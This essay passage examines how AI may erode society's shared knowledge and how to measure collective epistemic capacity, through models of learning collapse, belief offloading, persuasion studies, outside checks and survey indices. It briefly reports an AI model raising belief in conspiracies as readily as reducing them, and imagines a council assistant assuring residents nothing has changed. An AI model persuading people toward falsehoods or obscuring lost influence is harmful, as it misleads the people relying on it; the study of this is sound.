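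Then an AI system starts telling her what to write, so she has less reason to work out the rules and never posts the tip. Because the rules keep changing, the tenants' shared knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. As that knowledge shrinks, tenants gain less from learning about their own cases, so they learn even less.

A much simpler version shows where the tipping point comes from. Suppose shared knowledge starts at 80 points and shrinks by a fifth each year. If people keep learning, they add 16 points a year, which replaces the loss. The value of learning is the amount of shared knowledge multiplied by the share of the work that AI leaves to people, and people stop learning when this value falls below 20.

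| AI accuracy | Value of learning at the start | Do people keep learning? | Shared knowledge after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | Yes | 80 |
| 50% | 40 | Yes | 80 |
| 70% | 24 | Yes | 80 |
| 80% | 16 | No | 33 |

Lowering the AI's accuracy back to 50% may come too late to restart learning. At that accuracy, people learn only if shared knowledge is at least 40. After three years without learning it is 41, so they would start again, but after four years it is 33 and they would not. Switching the AI off for a year would then restart learning and raise shared knowledge to 42, enough for people to keep learning when the 50% accurate AI is switched back on.

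Acemoglu and colleagues' policy has the same two stages. The MIT Stone Center explains that a temporary ban on AI that gives such personal advice would let shared knowledge recover, and a permanent cap would then hold the AI's accuracy at the best level. This could be cruel, because the cap might bring back some of the wrongful refusals that the council's system had prevented, just to give tenants a reason to study the rules. In the model, pooling what people learn, for example in public forums, always leaves them better off. The council could publish anonymous appeal results without making its system worse.

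The model shows that collapse is possible, not that it is likely. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that the result depends on how sharply people cut back on learning when AI improves, which nobody has measured. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for leaving out overlapping generations. In a real town, a retired caseworker could still teach a young tenant what she had learned before the AI arrived, though only for a limited time.

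The best-known supporting evidence is a 25% fall in posts on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Some of the missing posts may have repeated questions that the site had already answered, so the amount of new knowledge shared could have fallen by much less.

People can also hand over a judgement without losing any skill. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls this belief offloading and distinguishes it from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving a password on a computer. A person offloads a belief when they adopt it because of what an AI system said, act on it, and keep relying on it. The resident is only looking up a fact if she asks the assistant for an appeal deadline, but she offloads a belief if it tells her that residents have as much say as ever, and she then skips the next council meeting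 and is still repeating the claim a year later.

Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading but don't measure how common it is. People have always taken beliefs from teachers, newspapers and friends, usually with good reason. The new danger is that a few AI models now advise millions of people, so one update could change what many of them believe. According to the Carnegie Endowment's review, people may learn less deeply from AI summaries than from web searches. This limited evidence is far from showing that people stop judging politics for themselves.

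### When AI has helped people see

In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Later experiments confirmed that these conversations reduce belief, even when people think they are talking to a human, and found that the reduction comes mostly from facts and evidence.

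So AI can correct a false belief that people have held for years. But *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could also increase such beliefs about as well as it reduced them. The people in these conversations could not tell from being persuaded whether the model was correcting or misleading them. The original study's result is reassuring in large part because a professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and found almost all of them true.

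Sharma and colleagues' study is a closer test, because it used AI to find out what AI was doing to people. Reading 1.5 million conversations at two minutes each would take one person about 25 working years, so Claude models rated them instead. That means Anthropic's product was used to evaluate itself. The researchers compared some of the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. That is a lenient test, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". But the researchers published their instructions to the models, so other people can repeat the work with a different company's AI.

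AI can also help people learn from each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used an AI system to turn small groups' opinions into shared statements. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that such tools could help far more people deliberate than the usual 50 to 200 in a citizens' assembly. AI would summarize thousands of comments, help people express themselves and keep discussions civil, but people would still make the decisions.

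This approach suits disempowerment better than correcting conspiracy theories does, because nobody has to know the right answer in advance. A thousand residents could each describe one refusal, and an AI summary might reveal a pattern that none of them had seen. The summary might also leave out the man who missed his deadline while in hospital, because AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, as Enríquez and his co-authors acknowledge. Residents could notice such omissions if the original comments were public and some residents read a few dozen of them.

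### Checks from outside the system

The argument that AI undermines its own remedy is therefore right when one unchecked system both provides a service and informs people about how the service affects them, but wrong about some other arrangements. A resident who relies on the council's assistant for both has no independent way to check its answers. She can still use AI, but she needs some evidence that the assistant's owner doesn't control and someone able to understand it.

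A rival AI system is the easiest source to consult, since asking it takes only a minute. Suppose two systems each have a 20% chance of wrongly saying that nothing has changed. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if half of each system's mistakes come from the same misleading document, both will be wrong about 11% of the time, and adding a third system with the same weakness lowers the chance that all of them are wrong only to about 10%.

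Shared sources misled AI systems in the midterms. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls fabricated survey data, which got into AI answers about 15 races. Rival systems are more useful if they learn from different material. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) finds that, in theory, replacing specialized local systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. This suggests that the resident would benefit more from a tenants' group's system trained on local appeals than from a third general chatbot.

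Tracing sources addresses the shared document directly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems to record where their information comes from and to make claims that others can test. But even a perfect record would have traced the AI's answer only as far as Wedgewood's published poll. The fraud came out because FiftyPlusOne, a site that collects polls, examined Wedgewood's raw data and asked the firm for comment. Tracing takes little effort once software does it, but somebody still has to investigate the original source.

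Forethought also proposes reliability tracking, in which AI would collect a person's or organization's claims and compare them with what later happened. If the council promised that a human would hear every appeal, the tracker could show how many appeals a human heard. But no event will settle a claim like "residents have as much say as ever".

Human spot checks of an AI assistant's explanations take more work than automated checks, but they don't depend on another AI system. If 2% of the explanations are wrong, someone who examines 150 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong explanation. At half an hour each, that takes 75 hours. The chance of catching one falls to 78% if the checker recognizes only half of the errors, so the method depends on the skills that AI may be eroding. Spot checks are also likely to miss rare problems. If one explanation in 10,000 is wrong, the checker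 has only a 1.5% chance of finding an error in the same 75 hours.

People will keep those skills only if they go on doing some of the work. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, and the council could create something similar by also giving 500 of its 10,000 applications a year to human caseworkers. The AI would still pay people the next day, while the caseworkers decided the same claims without seeing its answers. At the old rate of about 300 exceptions a year, the caseworkers would make around 15 exceptions that the AI did not. Residents could then argue about those cases instead of asking an assistant whether anything had changed.

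The old staff of 80 handled 125 applications each, so this would take four caseworkers, costing perhaps £160,000 a year in total. A council that automated to save money would be tempted to cut them first, particularly if the 15 cases embarrassed it. Residents would need enough influence to keep the four in their jobs, and would have to use it before seeing what the caseworkers found.

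## Whether a society's epistemic capacity can be measured

The four caseworkers would give residents a number to argue about, the 15 or so exceptions a year that the council's AI system didn't make. Nobody has a comparable number for collective epistemic capacity. People who want to start by strengthening this capacity need one, because they think AI may be weakening it and that better tools could protect it. A charity that pays for a fact-tracing tool can count its users, but it can't tell whether the country has become better at noticing things. Nor can anyone say how close a society is to the point where it could no longer recover.

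Several surveys and indices measure related things, such as reading, civic knowledge or press freedom, but none tests whether the public would notice its influence slowly declining if nobody pointed it out.

### Testing people one at a time

PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, tests how well people aged 16 to 65 can read, use numbers and solve problems. The forum essay on preconditions cites a rise in low literacy from 19% to 28% of American adults. Those figures come from PIAAC results published by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) reports that the average literacy score also fell by 12 points between 2017 and 2023.

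Some of that fall could be due to who took part. The American response rate was only 28%, and OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* advises "medium caution" about possible bias. The 2023 survey also estimated scores for people who didn't speak the test language, whom earlier rounds left out. But they represent only 0.9% of the US population in the survey, so they can explain at most about one of the nine points. When the OECD tried other ways of weighting the answers, no country's average moved by more than four points. But weighting can't correct for everything, and if poor readers have become more reluctant to take a reading test, the true decline is larger than reported.

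The decline extends beyond the United States. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills and why does it matter?* reports that the share of adults with low literacy or numeracy rose over about a decade in 11 of 27 countries and fell only in Denmark and Finland.

PIAAC tests whether people can use a text they are given. A customer with a top score would understand every word of the insurer's truthful announcement, but the test wouldn't show whether she would wonder who can now overturn a refusal. A country of excellent readers could also be stuck in pluralistic ignorance.

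Surveys of factual knowledge are more directly relevant to politics. In 2025, 70% of US adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's yearly civics survey could name all three branches of government, up from 47% in 2022. Adults rarely learn civics that quickly, so the rise probably reflects the news or changes in the survey more than greater understanding. Being able to name the branches also doesn't show that someone would notice if one of them stopped responding to citizens.

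Other surveys ask people to estimate a figure and treat the error as a misperception. In a 2022 YouGov survey, Americans guessed on average that 27% of the population was Muslim, when the true figure is about 1%. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue that people who are unsure shift almost any percentage towards the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones whatever the subject. Such errors need not come from prejudice or the media. The climate perception gap may also partly come from this tendency, since people guessed 43% when the true figure was 69%.

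### Asking experts about public debate

V-Dem, a research project that scores democracies, relies mostly on expert ratings. Typically five or more experts on a country rate each feature of its politics, and a statistical model combines their ratings. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that freedom of expression declined substantially in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11. Deliberation, roughly the habit of deciding things by public reasoning, declined in 26 and improved in 11.

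QoG's *Deliberative component index* is less useful for measuring a society's understanding than its name suggests, because it mostly covers elites. The guide to the data lists five components, and four of them are about politicians: whether they give reasons, appeal to the common good, respect counterarguments and consult widely. Only the fifth is about how far the rest of society joins in.

| Country | Deliberation, 2025 | Standard deviation | Liberal democracy, 2025 |
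|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Libya | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| New Zealand | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Vietnam | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| United States | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

Few people would conclude that Libyans are better placed than New Zealanders to notice a loss of influence. The expression index avoids such implausible results, but it measures whether people are free to speak, and people can speak freely about things they misunderstand.

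Experts also bring their own values, and someone who detests a government may hear no good reasons in its speeches. Little and Meng (2024) suggested that growing pessimism among experts might explain part of the recent decline in democracy scores, because more objective signs, such as how often incumbents lose elections, had changed little. V-Dem researchers replied that they could find little evidence of this bias. The bias would be harder to rule out in scores for deliberation, because nobody can count good reasons the way they count lost elections. According to Nord and colleagues, 61% of the experts are natives or residents of the main country they score. They know it well, but many also rely on the media they are rating.

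The scores are better at detecting a sudden collapse than a gradual decline. The American score for liberal democracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year. But four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, who think parts of the report overstate the global decline, point out that the scores of 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly that year. A society whose understanding declined slightly every year might look stable until it had lost a good deal.

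### How weights decide a ranking

Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) gives 41 European countries a score out of 100. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands share the top score of 71, and Kosovo has the lowest, 16. Education makes up 45% of the score, media freedom 40%, trust in other people 10% and online political participation 5%. The institute says these are predictors of media literacy and may not measure it directly.

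Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide which country comes out ahead. Both countries in this table are invented.

| | Education | Media freedom | Trust | Online participation | Score with the index's weights | Score with education at 55% and media freedom at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 59 | 63 |
| Country B | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

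The order reverses, although nobody in either country has learned or forgotten anything.

An index like this would also be hard to use as evidence that an intervention had worked. Its education scores come mostly from a reading test for 15-year-olds, so a course like the one in Bihar could make pupils much better at judging health claims without raising the score. And nobody could use the index to find out whether a free press helps people judge information, because a freer press raises the score by definition.

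Esser, Solis and Chan (2026) compare ten such indices in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* and find that most rely on proxies. They recommend using the scores to compare countries' risks, but warn against reading them as estimates of how much disinformation a country has.

### Groups around a table

Psychologists have tried to measure what a group can do together, separately from what its members can do alone. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups of two to five people tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. A single "collective intelligence" factor explained over 40% of the variation in the scores and was only weakly related to the members'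 own intelligence. Groups did better when members shared the speaking time more equally and were good at reading each other's feelings.

Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found instead that members' own IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and that sharing the talking did not help. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that a single factor described the data well. Riedl and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, then pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found support for a single factor. It depended more on how members worked together than on how skilled they were. It also predicted how groups did on tasks outside the test, which is a good sign that it measures something real.

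Generalizing from a small group to a country is a big step. Five people around a table can all hear each other, so a mistaken belief that nobody else is worried would not last long, and none of them makes money from the others' confusion.

### Epistemic security

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) define epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, spread and assess reliable information. In their workshops, experts worked through invented but plausible crises to identify what would stop people from deciding in time. Seger and colleagues warn, for example, that competition for attention rewards striking claims over true ones, that closed communities reject challenges to their views, and that technology makes sources harder to judge.

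A later paper, *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising. If so, a measure would need to track the capacity a society needs as well as the capacity it has. Suppose a society's capacity stays at 60 while the capacity it needs to cope with its problems rises from 50 to 70. The society gets into trouble even though its capacity hasn't declined, and someone who tracked only its capacity would see nothing wrong.

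The newest versions are broader. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a report for the British think tank Demos, describes a society's collective ability to produce and use trustworthy information. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* says this includes supply chains and infrastructure for information, such as journalism, research and messaging apps. Higgins and Martin (2025), in *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, also for Demos, argue that democracy works only when people can see and trust all three. That may be a good way to diagnose a democracy, but accountability is a form of power, so if a measure of understanding included it, high scorers would have more influence by definition.

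None of these frameworks includes a score. Researchers could create one by running the same drill in many towns and timing how long each took to work out what was happening. But people in a drill know that something is wrong, which they might not notice if they were gradually losing influence.

### Comparing the loss with what people notice

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost. Their economic indicators include labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content people still make and how close people's relationships with AI become. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and also the complexity of legislation, because people struggle to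 influence laws they can't follow.

Some of these would be hard to count. If a claims handler clicks "confirm" on 200 AI refusals a day, a survey of company decisions might record 200 human decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people, and that nobody knows where the tipping points are.

Still, indicators of lost influence make it possible to measure a noticing gap, the difference between what has changed and what people think has changed. Labour's share is a convenient place to start because governments already publish it. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year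 below half since records began in 1929. (Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of about 60%, but theirs is a share of GDP from a different dataset, so a survey would have to say exactly which share it meant.)

Nobody seems to have asked Americans what they think this share is. All the survey answers in the table are invented, and so is everything in it for 2031.

| | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual labour share | 49.6% | 45% |
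| Average guess | 52% | 52% |
| Say the labour share has fallen in the past five years (it has) | 46% | 48% |
| Say output per hour has fallen in the past five years (it has risen) | 40% | 40% |

The gap between the guess and the truth grows from 2.4 to 7 points because the guess didn't fall along with the share. The small gap in 2026 would not prove that people were well informed, since someone who knows nothing about the subject and says "about half" is almost exactly right that year.

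Asking people about the direction of change is a better test, but it needs a control. In 2026, 46% correctly say that labour's share has fallen, but 40% also say that output per hour has fallen, so many of them probably think everything is getting worse. The difference between the two answers is 6 points in 2026 and 8 points in 2031. On these figures, very few additional people noticed as labour's share fell by almost a tenth.

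Follow-up questions could test the rest of collective epistemic capacity. Asking people why labour's share fell would test whether they understood the change, and asking how many other people had noticed it would test whether they had communicated. Even then, labour's share is only a rough guide to bargaining power. Directors' salaries count as employees' pay, so if the insurer sacked its claims handlers and paid the savings to its directors, the share would stay the same.

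### What a score would have to predict

Rich, free countries tend to do well on many of these measures. Denmark is at the top of both V-Dem's liberal democracy ranking and the Media Literacy Index, and is one of the two countries with fewer low-skilled adults than before. Danes probably also have more say over their government than most people. This fits equally well with the view that understanding brings influence and with Gaventa's view that powerlessness affects what people see. It would also be true if wealth brought both understanding and influence.

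In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues distinguish a society's ability to form shared judgements from its ability to act on them through accountable institutions. A measure of understanding should cover only the first ability, so that researchers can check whether the first leads to the second.

They also describe how AI can make a measure unreliable. Officials may treat a long, well-argued comment on a proposed rule as a sign that somebody cares about it, but once AI writes the comments, they can no longer tell whether anybody does. Similarly, AI-written posts could raise an index that counts online participation while people paid less attention to politics.

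A useful score would have to predict how soon people notice a change that affects them, whether they find the right cause, and whether they know that others have noticed too. It would also have to predict these things better than income, schooling and press freedom do. If 60 councils were about to automate housing benefit, researchers could score the residents of each town beforehand, then record how many months pass before a local paper or a public meeting reports that claimants no longer get exceptions. If high-scoring towns take four months and otherwise similar low-scoring towns take fourteen, the score measures something real. The researchers could then check whether noticing sooner brought the exceptions back, and whether it did so only where councillors had small majorities and needed the votes.

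Sixty councils are unlikely to automate at the same time, so it would make sense to start with smaller, more frequent changes. Britain's statistics office counted 2,529 products that shrank between 2012 and 2017, many of them without a cut in price. Like the Egyptian loaves, they shrank with no announcement to tell shoppers what others had noticed. Researchers could ask people which products had shrunk and how many other shoppers they thought had noticed. A smaller chocolate bar is much easier to spot than a missing right of appeal, so a score that failed this test would not be worth trying on the councils.
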